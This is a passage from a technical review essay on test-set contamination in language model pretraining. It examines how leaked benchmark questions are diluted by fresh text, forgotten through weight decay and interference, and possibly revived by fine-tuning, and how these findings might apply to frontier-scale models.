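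The estimated floor is also suspiciously high. The paper gives it as 3.594 in one passage and 0.359 in another. Only the higher number fits the rest of the results, because a loss below 0.359 after one copy would mean a typical probability of about 70% or more for each correct token, which is unlikely given that scores barely moved. But a floor of 3.594 would mean that even a model with unlimited compute gave the correct token a typical probability of under 3%. Worked solutions are full of routine algebra and stock phrases, which a far better model should predict much more easily.

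A model could also reach a lower loss across the test by learning how competition solutions usually run, without memorising particular problems. One copy of MATH contains 1.4 million tokens of competition mathematics in the test's own layout, which ordinary web text rarely resembles. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems did lower the test loss of clean models. To measure how much of the single-copy effect comes from memorisation, the researchers would have to plant only half of the test set in the training data and compare the loss on the two halves.

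The single-copy result is thus good evidence that small models respond to a leak of 0.02% to 0.2% of their data, on a measure far more sensitive than the score. A claim about infinite compute needs a much longer curve. Scores stayed near their clean level up to about 10 copies, so the effect of a single copy would not have been visible on a leaderboard.

### Sixteen times as much fresh text

The researchers then extended training to 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the compute-optimal amount. They kept the number of copies fixed and added only new web text, so the contamination share in the longest run was a sixteenth of its original value.

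The loss on the test solutions fell with longer training when there were few copies, but rose when there were many. Training on more web text makes a model better at predicting text in general but also weakens its memory of the leaked text, and in heavily contaminated models the second effect was larger. Dilution therefore works for written solutions as well as for multiple-choice questions, and at far higher doses than Bordt and colleagues tested.

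The copy count at which longer training stopped helping was about 32 for the 34M model, 10 for the 62M model and 1 for the 93M model. The researchers infer that the boost from contamination disappears more readily in larger models. Other readings are possible, because the crossover compares each contaminated model with a shorter run of the same model, not with an otherwise identical model trained without contamination.

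Suppose longer training lowers a clean model's loss from 4.0 to 3.5 and completely erases the effect of any leak. If a small leak had initially lowered the loss by 0.3, longer training would lower it further, from 3.7 to 3.5. If a larger leak had initially lowered it by 0.8, longer training would raise it from 3.2 to 3.5. The crossover is the leak size at which the initial benefit equals the general improvement, so a lower crossover may mean only that larger models initially gained more from each leaked copy.

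Dilution in the larger models' larger corpora doesn't explain the shift. If the initial benefit depended only on the contaminated share of the data, a larger corpus would raise the number of copies at the crossover. The 34M model's crossover was at 32 copies, or 6.6% of its data. The 93M model would have needed 88 copies to reach the same share, but its crossover was at 1 copy, or 0.08%.

A longer run could also matter because a model that has barely learned to predict text may retain less from each copy, whatever its size. By the paper's batch-size formula, the compute-optimal 34M run had only about 1,000 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 250. The 93M run had about 2,000 updates. Parameters and training length rose together in this experiment, so we can't use the crossover to separate their effects.

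Wei, Godbole and colleagues varied size and data separately in the Hubble models, and found that the larger model memorised more when trained on the same data. This suggests that size matters, so the lower crossover in the MATH models does not show that larger models are less sensitive to a leak.

### When copies grow with the corpus

All these experiments share one condition. The researchers chose the number of copies, and it stayed the same when they enlarged the corpus. For a test set of $T$ tokens with $R$ copies in a corpus of $D$ tokens, the contamination share is

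$$s = \frac{R\,T}{D}.$$

If $D$ grows tenfold and $R$ stays at 4, the share falls to a tenth of its old value. If $R$ rises to 12, the share falls to 30%, and if $R$ rises to 40, the share stays the same. In that last case, a larger model trained on the larger corpus could memorise the test set better than its predecessor did, because it would have more capacity.

A developer who enlarges a corpus by collecting more web pages of the same kind should expect roughly the third case, unless filters remove the additional copies. Contamination may be worse for popular benchmarks, since people keep quoting and discussing them after publication. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) makes the related argument that test data, including rewordings that exact-match filters miss, accumulates as training corpora grow.

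Training for several passes over the same corpus doesn't dilute a leak either. Four passes turn 4 copies into 16 exposures but also quadruple the number of training tokens, so the leak's share of them stays the same. The Chinchilla multiple is therefore a guide to dilution only if it excludes repeated text. If a developer repeats only selected sources, such as mathematics pages, and one of them contains the leak, the leak's share of the training data rises.

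## Forgetting: how later training overwrites an early leak

Forgetting depends on when the leak occurs and what the model trains on afterwards, while dilution depends on the leak's share of the training data. A longer run usually increases both, because it lowers that share and puts more text after most of the leaked copies. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the share fixed and change when the leak occurs.

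Wei, Godbole and colleagues varied when the leak occurred in six more 1B Hubble models, all trained on 100 billion tokens with the same planted texts and copy counts. They put every copy in the first or second half of training for two models, and in a single quarter for the other four. The leak made up 0.08% of each model's training data. The final model had not memorised texts planted in the first quarter, but texts planted in the last quarter were memorised more than the same texts spread over the whole run.

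The first-quarter model learned the texts and then lost them over the next 75 billion tokens, about 3.3 times its compute-optimal amount. To check whether it had been too undeveloped to learn them at all, the researchers tested the models every 2,000 steps on Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences with 256 copies each. In all four quarter runs, memorisation rose while the copies were appearing in training, peaked when they stopped, and then decayed.

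### From a peak to no measurable gap

Bordt and colleagues also studied how a model forgets benchmark questions. They trained a 124M-parameter model on 15 times the compute-optimal amount of text and inserted all copies of the questions after it had seen one compute-optimal amount and before it had seen two. They avoided the very start of training because earlier research suggests that a model forgets text faster before it has learned good representations.

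The loss gap between leaked and held-out questions peaked when the leak ended. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount of training data for this model, the gap had shrunk considerably, but the model still scored higher on the leaked questions at every copy count. After five times that amount, its accuracy on leaked and held-out questions no longer differed detectably, even for questions with 144 copies.

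Bordt and colleagues report only that the gap in loss, which is a more sensitive measure than accuracy, kept narrowing. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a possible remaining effect at 144 copies in their OLMo-2 model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could also bring a hidden effect back, and *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares contaminated and clean models again after these stages.

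The effect of a single exposure to ordinary text fades more clearly. Bordt and Pawelczyk swapped in whole batches of new web text, about 2.1 million tokens each, at nine points in the training of their 1.5B model. They compared the model's loss on three of these batches with that of the clean twin, which never trained on them. The loss dropped sharply after the model trained on a batch and reached its lowest point about 25 steps later. They suspect that the delay comes from momentum, in which the optimiser averages recent gradients, so one batch influences several updates. The loss then rose back to the twin's level.

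### Why some studies find that forgetting stops

Earlier work had suggested that forgetting is never complete. In experiments by Tirumala and colleagues, it stopped at a level called the forgetting baseline. But they trained on the same dataset for many epochs, or passes through the data. They added an extra batch of text at the 14th, 39th or 63rd epoch, and the choice of epoch hardly affected the baseline.

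To test whether repetition mattered, Bordt and colleagues changed their 124M experiment. After the second compute-optimal amount of data, they trained the model on the same 100 million tokens, making 25 passes for each further compute-optimal amount. The loss gap shrank at first, as before, but then settled above zero. Forgetting therefore requires fresh text, not just more training steps. A likely reason is that the model soon fits the repeated text so well that this text produces only small updates, while new text keeps producing larger ones that disturb more of what the model stored earlier.

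Repetition explains only part of the conflict. The forgetting baseline also includes tokens that a model would get right in any text, so, unlike the contamination gap, it would stay above zero even if the model had completely forgotten the batch.

The repeated-data experiment is also an extreme case, with hundreds of passes through 100 million tokens. Four passes through trillions of tokens would still leave an enormous amount of other text between one copy of a question and the next, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much that milder repetition slows forgetting.

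### Four copies in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B

Bordt and colleagues tested larger models by continuing the training of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, using the original runs as the uncontaminated comparison. They inserted four copies of every question in HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PiQA at a single point in training. Even this partial run took six weeks on four H100 GPUs for the 7B model.

| | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
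|---|---|---|
| Training step at which the leak began | 369,000 | 300,000 |
| Average rise in accuracy | 15 points | 17 points |
| Further training, as a share of the steps remaining | 1% | 13% |
| Part of the rise that disappeared | 96% | 87% |

For the 7B model, the 13% amounts to 25,000 steps. If each step used about four million tokens, as in OLMo-1B, that is 100 billion tokens, or about 0.7 times the compute-optimal amount. Most of the effect of four copies had therefore disappeared before the model had trained on another compute-optimal amount of text.

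HellaSwag and PiQA scores were still about 2 points too high, however. WinoGrande and ARC-Easy scores no longer differed statistically significantly from the clean model's, but removing 87% of a 17-point rise leaves 2.2 points on average, so these two benchmarks had probably kept a gap of similar size that the confidence intervals were too wide to reveal. The experiment stopped after 13% of the remaining training, so a full run might have removed the rest.

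OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, and it needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same proportion. When Bordt and colleagues stretched the 1B model's forgetting curve by this factor along the token axis, it lined up closely with the 7B curve. If this holds generally, later training is best measured in Chinchilla multiples, because models of any size would forget about the same proportion after a given multiple.

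The evidence for that comes from two models, and the match was judged by eye. The leaks also entered at different Chinchilla multiples, because both models had trained on roughly the same number of tokens at that point. Testing a third model size would be much better, because almost any rule that makes larger models forget more slowly can be made to roughly fit two curves.

### How weight decay fades an old update

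Bordt and colleagues looked for a cause of forgetting in AdamW, the optimiser that most developers use to train language models. At each step, AdamW uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter, to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero.

Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters after step $t$, $\gamma_t$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. AdamW rescales the averaged gradient into an update direction $\hat g_t$. The whole step is then

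$$\theta_t = (1-\gamma_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \gamma_t\,\hat g_t.$$

The first term shrinks the old parameters and the second adds what the model learns from the current batch. After two steps, starting from $\theta_0$, the parameters are

$$\theta_2 = (1-\gamma_2\lambda)(1-\gamma_1\lambda)\,\theta_0 - (1-\gamma_2\lambda)\,\gamma_1\hat g_1 - \gamma_2\hat g_2.$$

The second step has shrunk the first update by a factor of $1-\gamma_2\lambda$. Every later step shrinks it again, so after $T$ steps

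$$\theta_T = w_0\,\theta_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\gamma_t\,\hat g_t, \qquad w_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\gamma_i\lambda).$$

The final parameters are a weighted sum of the starting values and all the updates. The weight $w_t$ on update $t$, which Bordt and colleagues call the cumulative weight decay, is the fraction of that update that remains at the end of training.

To find how long an update takes to fade, take the logarithm of the product and use the fact that $\log(1-x)\le -x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. If $T$ now counts the steps since the update and $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ is the average learning rate over those steps, then

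$$\log w \le -\lambda\sum_i \gamma_i = -\lambda\,\gamma_{\text{avg}}\,T.$$

The remaining fraction is therefore no larger than a chosen $\varepsilon$ once

$$T \ge \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda\,\gamma_{\text{avg}}}.$$

With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0001, an update falls to half its original size after about 69,000 steps and to 1% after $4.6/0.00001$, or about 460,000 steps. At four million tokens per step, 460,000 steps is 1.8 trillion tokens, around 13 times the compute-optimal amount for a 7B model.

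Weight decay shrinks everything the model has learned from earlier text, including grammar and facts. Later text keeps reinforcing grammar and common facts, but a leaked question gets no reinforcement after its last copy.

### How much of the forgetting weight decay explains

Changing the weight decay changes how fast a model forgets leaked questions. Bordt and colleagues took their 124M model just after the leak and continued training it with four weight decay values. At the strongest setting, the effect of questions leaked 144 times faded over about 120 steps, while the plot for the default of 0.1 covers 62,500 steps. In all four runs, the measured effect of the leak fell faster than the cumulative weight decay.

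But the model also forgot with weight decay turned off. Forgetting was somewhat slower, especially for questions with 144 copies, and a statistically significant accuracy gap remained after five further compute-optimal amounts of training. Weight decay therefore speeds up forgetting and may help complete it, but much of the forgetting has another cause.

The Hubble timing runs suggest the same conclusion. Those models trained for 48,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004. If the decay works as in AdamW, updates from the first quarter of training would keep about a third to a half of their original size at the end of the run. Weight decay alone therefore seems unable to explain why the model no longer showed any memory of the texts, though a test can also miss a memory that has only partly faded.

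Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested the averaging account on a much larger scale. They trained models with 111M to 3.9B parameters, then measured each final model's loss on its own training batches and plotted the losses in training order. The curve dips at the batches the model retained best. It would be flat if the model had retained every batch equally well.

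The weights in the AdamW sum, which include the learning rate at each step, predicted much of the shape of these curves but overestimated how well the model retained early batches. Bergsma and colleagues explain that each update is based on the model's parameters at that step, so it may no longer lower the loss on its batch once later training has changed those parameters. They could predict the curves well after adding a second factor that reduces the influence of early updates.

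The shape of the forgetting curve depended mainly on the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps. When this product and the number of tokens per parameter matched, the curves of models whose training compute differed by a factor of 1,000 nearly coincided. Training for more steps therefore makes a model forget more of what it saw at a given fraction of the run only if the developer keeps the learning rate and weight decay the same. Halving the weight decay while doubling the number of steps, for example, leaves the product unchanged.

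The decay of an early update also does not prove that the model has forgotten the leaked question. Training computes every later update from parameters that the early text helped to shape, so the final model might be different without that text even if its direct contribution has shrunk to nothing. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on their experiments for the claim that forgetting is at least as fast as the cumulative decay.

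The formula is useful because it needs only the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay, so it can give estimates for runs that are too expensive to repeat. It suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10%, assuming its developers used a weight decay of 0.1. Bordt and colleagues present both figures as heuristic estimates.

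The formula underestimates how much the 124M model forgot. By the formula, even the starting parameters still had some weight at the end of the full run, but the accuracy gap had closed long before then. If large models behave the same way, they forget more than these percentages suggest. However, the evidence for this comes from the 124M model with 144 copies, and the direct test at 7B didn't vary the weight decay. The percentages are also of little use for a leak spread over the whole run. In Llama 3 405B, 90% of the copies would come after the part of training that counts as forgotten under the formula.

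### Updates from other text

Updates from other texts can overwrite a memory more selectively than weight decay does. Eichin and colleagues measured this in the Pythia models. They split the change in a sequence's loss at each training step into the effects of the sequence's own occurrence, the other training texts and weight decay. Each effect is a product:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\,\text{sensitivity} \times \text{size of update} \times \text{alignment}$$

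Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the sequence reacts to changes in the parameters. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the update lowers the loss on the sequence, zero if the update leaves it unchanged, and negative if the update raises it.

Of the 64 sequences that the final model could recite, half appeared more than five times in the training data and half appeared five times or fewer. In Pythia-1B, updates from other text began to oppose the often-repeated sequences by step 256, and did so increasingly until the end of training. Weight decay also opposed them. For the rare sequences, alignment with updates from other text stayed near zero for most of training, so the model could change a great deal without forgetting them.

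This fits the fading of heavily repeated leaks. While the copies keep coming, each one reverses the forgetting caused by other text, and when they stop, the forgetting accumulates. The result for rare sequences suggests that a model could keep some items from a small leak indefinitely. But Eichin and colleagues selected those sequences because the finished model could recite them. The model never memorised, or later forgot, most of the vast number of rare texts it saw, so the selected sequences are a poor guide to what happens to a typical leaked question.

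Other text and weight decay counteracted memorisation less in larger models, which could be why OLMo-7B needed more tokens to forget than OLMo-1B. In the largest Pythia models, weight decay even helped slightly, on average, to preserve the memorised sequences, so estimates of forgetting based on weight decay should be treated with caution for a model with 405 billion parameters. The measurements are also limited because Eichin and colleagues had to simulate updates at saved checkpoints, leave out momentum and estimate part of the optimiser's state, and they tested no model larger than 6.9B.

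### Spacing and the end of training

In runs with randomly placed copies, Bordt and colleagues found the largest contamination gap for questions whose copies had an average position near the middle of training. By chance, some questions had most of their copies early and others had most of them late. The researchers pooled all the copy counts and sorted the questions by the average position of their copies. Questions with an early average position had the smallest gap, as expected from forgetting. If forgetting were the only factor, however, a model would remember a question best when all its copies came at the end.

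They interpret this as an effect of spacing. When a question's copies are spread evenly over the run, their average position is near the middle, and the model may retain the question better because each copy refreshes the memory. The average alone doesn't prove this, because copies at 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of the run have the same average position as copies at 48%, 49%, 51% and 52%. The interpretation is plausible, though, because random placement produces widely spread copies much more often than a tight cluster. A direct test would fix the average position and vary the distance between copies.

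The Hubble result seems to conflict with this, because copies confined to the last quarter of training had a larger effect than copies spread over the whole run. But the two comparisons are not equivalent, because the last-quarter model received every copy in a quarter of the usual time, so the texts appeared four times as often during that period. In the runs by Bordt and colleagues, a question whose copies appeared late on average could still have copies scattered over much of the training.

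The learning rate may also matter. In the AdamW sum, a late update has had little time to fade, but it may have been small to begin with, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. Bergsma and colleagues found that, for this reason, the best-retained batches often came before the end of training. When they cut the learning rate to 1% of its maximum after 70% of the run, the model best retained text from before the cut. When they lowered it steadily to zero, retention got worse again for batches from the final steps.

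They then tested whether developers can use such a curve to decide where to put valuable data. They trained 610M-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, moving a 5-billion-token block rich in code to a different tenth of the run each time. The models did best on unseen code when the block came where the curve was lowest. The same reasoning may explain why Llama 3 405B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, did not improve after the model trained on the benchmark's practice problems near the end of its run.

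Wei, Godbole and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training so that the model has time to forget it. This is hard to do with leaked test questions, because a developer who knew where they were would delete them. A disproportionate number of leaked copies may instead arrive late in pretraining, when little training remains to overwrite them. Bergsma and colleagues note that many developers now increase the share of high-quality text, mathematics, code or instructions in the final stages of pretraining, and benchmark questions are probably more common in such sources than in ordinary web pages.

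## Whether a forgotten leak can return after fine-tuning

"Forgotten" can mean either that the contamination gap has closed, so the model does no better on leaked questions than on comparable ones, or that the information has gone from the model's parameters. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, makes a similar distinction for copyrighted text between what a model has memorised and what can be extracted from its outputs, since a model can hold a text that it doesn't produce.

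A contaminated model can still retain information about a leaked question when it is no more accurate than a clean model, because accuracy changes only when the right option overtakes the wrong ones. Suppose the right option scores −2.3 in the contaminated model and −2.6 in an otherwise identical clean model, while the top wrong option scores −2.1 in both. Both models get the question wrong, so there is no gap in accuracy. If fine-tuning on similar questions then raises the right option by 0.3 in both models and leaves the wrong option unchanged, the contaminated model reaches −2.0 and gets the question right, while the clean one reaches −2.3 and still gets it wrong. The gap returns even though fine-tuning changed the scores in both models by the same amount.

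An average can also hide changes on individual questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose chance of solving a question is higher than a clean model's on half the questions and lower by the same amount on the other half. The two models have the same average, although they differ on every question. The paper is about ways to suppress memorised answers, but differences can cancel out in this way in any average gap.

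### Five leaked copies followed by clean post-training

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim tested whether fine-tuning can reopen the score gap between contaminated and clean models after it has closed. They continued pretraining four published base models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1B and 4B) on 25 billion tokens each. About 15 billion were educational web text, 6.5 billion were mathematics problems with solutions, and the rest was code. They trained one copy of each model without the leak and a second copy with the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP (short Python programming tasks) inserted five times at random positions in the first 2 billion tokens.

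They then post-trained both copies on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no test items. One version used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions. Another used reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question, here sixteen, and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. On GSM8K, a correct final number earned two points and a correct layout earned smaller rewards.

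During pretraining, the contaminated Qwen2.5-1.5B model's scores jumped when it trained on the leaked data, then fell back to the clean model's level. By the end of pretraining, there was no consistent gap between contaminated and clean models at any size. After post-training, the contaminated models were ahead by more than 2 percentage points in every reported case except Qwen2.5-0.5B after SFT on GSM8K. That model had the largest gap, about 4 points, after GRPO. For the other models, the gap was larger after SFT than after GRPO.

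SFT and GRPO had different effects on two related benchmarks that had not leaked, GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K questions) and HumanEval (another set of Python tasks). SFT barely changed the gap between contaminated and clean models on these benchmarks. After GRPO, the contaminated models were ahead on them too, though by less than on the leaked benchmarks.

To study model size, Kocyigit and Yildirim subtracted the contaminated model's advantage on GSM-Plus from its advantage on GSM8K. After SFT, this difference was greater in the larger models, so more of their advantage was specific to the leaked test. After GRPO, it was smaller in the larger models, and sometimes negative. They conclude that larger models trained with GRPO turn more of the leaked data into general skill. But the study includes only two sizes from each model family, and a difference between two small gaps is noisier than either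 gap.

### How strong the evidence is

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. With the formula in the paper, the 95% interval for the gap between two models that score around 60% is ±3.7 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points is not significant for a single pair of models. Showing that the gap grew during post-training is even harder, because the gap before post-training has a similar interval. If the errors are independent, the increase is uncertain by about ±5 points, and a 2-point gap measured after post-training could have existed before it.

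These intervals may be too wide because the formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. If one model was right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, a paired comparison would give an interval of about ±2.4 points. But the intervals leave out variation between training runs, which would widen them.

The agreement between models is more persuasive than any one gap. After GRPO, all four contaminated models scored more than 2 points higher on GSM8K than their uncontaminated counterparts. If each were equally likely to come out ahead or behind, all four would be ahead one time in 16, and a lead of more than 2 points in all four would be rarer still. The SFT results aren't four more independent tests, because the SFT models start from the same four pretrained pairs. The coding evidence is weaker. Kocyigit and Yildirim show it only for the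 larger models because the small ones gave noisy results, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its interval is about ±10 points.

Earlier exposure to the benchmark is another complication. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problem from a newer benchmark. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) found weaker evidence of exposure in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. Excluding completions that other model families could also produce, it completed 5.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with at most 1.6% for models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

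There are similar signs for GSM8K itself. *DCR* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B a contamination score of 36.1% on the benchmark before any deliberate leak. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs of GSM8K leakage in Gemma-2-2B, a predecessor of the Gemma 3 models. Those signs disappeared when the researchers changed the meaning of the arithmetic operators.

Both twins in the post-training experiment inherited any exposure their base model had, so that exposure doesn't by itself create a gap between them, but it could change the gap's size. If the clean model had already learned some of the test questions, the gap understates the effect of a new leak. If the five copies reinforced earlier memorization, the effect may last longer than that of a new leak.

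The timing of the leak matters as well. Kocyigit and Yildirim used a small, constant learning rate, like the one at the end of a normal pretraining run. After the leak, the 0.5B model saw about 2.3 times its compute-optimal amount of data, and the 4B model saw only 0.3 times. The experiment therefore resembles a leak near the end of pretraining. An early leak would be followed by many more large updates, which might leave less for post-training to bring back.

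### Answers or format

The leaked questions had exactly the same layout as the evaluation: the question, then "Let's think step by step", then a solution. A model trained on five copies of them could have learned the answers or become better at working in that layout.

The SFT result suggests that the advantage came from remembering answers rather than from knowing the format. Both twins practised the same layout on thousands of questions during SFT, so any earlier advantage in format should have become small. The contaminated models still gained an advantage on GSM8K without a matching one on GSM-Plus, as they would if they remembered particular questions.

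The GRPO result is more ambiguous. GRPO trained the models in a new layout, with tags around the reasoning and the answer, but the evaluation used the old layout. Only the contaminated models had practised the old layout on the leaked questions, which could raise their scores on both GSM8K and GSM-Plus even if they were no better at mathematics. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the prompt and the quality of the leaked solutions both contributed. GSM-Plus is also a poor test of general skill here, because remembering a GSM8K solution may help with an altered version of the same question.

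As with the MATH models, leaking only half of the test set would separate the two explanations. But each half of GSM8K would have only about 660 questions, too few to reliably detect a 2-point gap.

Another way to look for stored answers is to train a model by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. When Wu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its score on MATH-500 rose, while Llama's changed little or fell. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards. They conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve answers it memorised in pretraining.

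Format explains part of this gain too. The Qwen base model did much worse when its questions came in a chat template, and much of the improvement only returned it to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a small gain even on a benchmark that the researchers consider clean. The same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which they attribute mainly to format. But on MATH-500, the reference answers became more probable while the text as a whole became less probable. The researchers could also raise or lower the score on contaminated questions by adjusting certain neurons in the middle layers. However, they classed questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before the training and right afterwards, so they partly assumed what they were trying to explain. Neither study had a version of Qwen trained without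 the leaked questions for comparison, so the controlled leak is better evidence despite its small effects.

### When fine-tuning raises the loss

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took small models that had been trained from scratch with copies of the MATH test and fine-tuned them on MATH's separate training problems, in the same layout as the leaked test. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test solutions for models trained with fewer than 10 leaked copies, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss with more.

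Their explanation is that fine-tuning both teaches the model the general form of competition solutions and overwrites the ones it memorised. To check the first effect, they changed the numbers in the test problems so that the memorised solutions no longer applied. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on these new problems in 14 of 17 conditions. In a heavily contaminated model, the loss of memorised solutions outweighed this improvement.

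This is consistent with the reopened gap, because Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning. A contaminated model can get worse and still be far ahead of a clean one. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a clean model's loss from 4.0 to 3.0 and raises a contaminated model's from 0.5 to 0.8. The contaminated model has forgotten something, but its loss is still 2.2 lower. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a fall in test performance after fine-tuning may be a sign of decontamination, but for the same reason, such a fall can't show that decontamination is complete.

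The doses were also very different. If a GSM8K question and its solution take 200 tokens, the five copies made up about 0.005% of the 25 billion tokens, compared with at least 0.2% for ten copies of MATH. The MATH copies were also spread through the whole run, so much of the leak's effect remained when fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning could therefore erase much more memorization than it could bring back. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that Kocyigit and Yildirim added their leak to models that had already been pretrained. Those models were also larger.

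### Latent memories

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that a model can hold text it doesn't reproduce, in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They studied checkpoints of Pythia-1B and of Amber-7B, another model with public training data. They selected texts that appeared once in training and were hard to compress, which excluded simple repeated patterns. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 32 tokens of a text and counted the token edits needed to turn its continuation into the real next 64 tokens.

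At step 10,000, Pythia-1B's continuations of some texts needed more than 50 edits to match the originals. Within the next 10,000 steps, the model reproduced these texts almost correctly, although it had not seen them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories and suggested that later training had acted like random noise on the weights and happened to uncover them. To test this, they added a small amount of random noise to every weight of the step-10,000 model, repeated this 200 times, and kept the best continuation of each text. The noise recovered latent texts, but not texts that the model never memorised or had not yet seen.

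Sampling 200 continuations at each of four temperatures did not recover the latent texts, but they were still detectable from their loss, which was much lower than the loss on the other texts.

Duan and colleagues chose the latent texts because they later reappeared, so the result is weak evidence of how often a typical leaked question survives. The vast majority of texts in their sample were not memorised at either of the first two checkpoints. Similar text in the training data may also have helped some of the latent texts reappear. The published examples include an automated message from an Ubuntu chat channel and a website disclaimer, and both probably have many close variants online. Duan and colleagues excluded texts that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example, but shorter overlaps could remain.

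*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such overlaps can matter. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text containing email addresses, each of which occurred once. They could not extract some addresses soon after the model was trained on them, but could do so after it was trained on other addresses. This "assisted memorisation" accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. When the researchers removed later text that shared names with 177 such addresses, only 10 became extractable. When they repeated the training with different data, an address became extractable again in only about 36% of trials.

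If test questions behave like email addresses, fine-tuning on closely related questions should bring back more of a leak than fine-tuning on unrelated text. GSM8K's training questions are about as closely related to its test questions as possible, so the post-training experiment may show more recovery than a general-purpose assistant would. But an email address is much shorter than a worked solution and easier to complete from a familiar name.

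Fine-tuning can also make stored text harder to extract. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that about 30% of the code samples extracted from pretrained models could no longer be extracted after fine-tuning. *Memorization* (2025) reports that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost nothing from the tested books. Fine-tuning it on 500 or more examples noticeably restored its recall of five of them, which instruction tuning had suppressed but not erased. Its recall of four other books did not improve.

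Recitation tests on a fine-tuned model can miss a leak. Anand found almost no model-specific recall of MATH-500 in two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-Math, although Wu and colleagues had found the 7B base model reciting over half of the problems. The reasoning models may still benefit from the leak when solving the problems, but Anand had no clean versions to check against.

### What a measurement during pretraining can show

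If the gap has closed by the end of pretraining, the leak no longer raises that model's score on that benchmark, in that question format, by more than the margin of error. This is enough to judge a base model's published score, but an assistant built from the same model may still have an inflated score, even if the post-training data contains no leaks.

If the average loss on leaked and held-out answers is the same, fine-tuning probably has less to amplify than if only the accuracies match. Even then, the model could retain a few leaked answers without a noticeable difference in average loss.

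A stronger test would start with a model that was exposed to the leak early and then trained on many times the compute-optimal amount of fresh text, such as Bordt and colleagues' 124M model. Researchers would fine-tune it and an otherwise identical clean model on the same related questions, then compare them on leaked and held-out items. If the gap stayed closed, that would be much better evidence that the information was gone. The reopened gaps of 2 to 4 points come from models with far less training after the leak, so they show that recovery is plausible after a late leak but not whether it can happen after an early one.

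## Whether the finding carries over to the largest models

Bordt and colleagues conclude that individual test questions quite likely don't matter in "the data-intensive training runs of many recent LLMs". The largest model they tested had 7B parameters. Extending their conclusion to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, takes five premises:

1. Developers train frontier models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount.
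2. The number of copies of each test question doesn't grow in step with the corpus.
3. The copies come early in training, so plenty of clean text follows them.
4. The leaks are exact copies, like those in the experiments.
5. Post-training doesn't bring back an effect that had faded during pretraining.

Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment casts some doubt on the last premise, because contaminated models whose gap seemed to have closed were usually 2 to 4 points ahead of their clean counterparts after post-training. Whether the other four premises hold depends on how developers train large models and what the training data contains.

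### How much text the largest models see for their size

Llama 3 405B is a dense model, meaning every token passes through all its parameters. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal amount for 405B parameters is 8.1 trillion, so its Chinchilla multiple is only 1.9.

Many other large models are mixtures of experts. They contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For example, Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI, has 400B parameters in total, uses 13B of them for each token, and trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Its Chinchilla multiple is 65 if one counts only the parameters used for each token and 2 if one counts them all.

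| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Multiple, active | Multiple, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 8B | 15T | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 70B | 15T | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405B | 405B | 15T | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Trinity Nano | 6B | 1B | 10T | 500 | 83 |
| Trinity Mini | 26B | 3B | 10T | 167 | 19 |
| Trinity Large | 400B | 13B | 17T | 65 | 2.1 |

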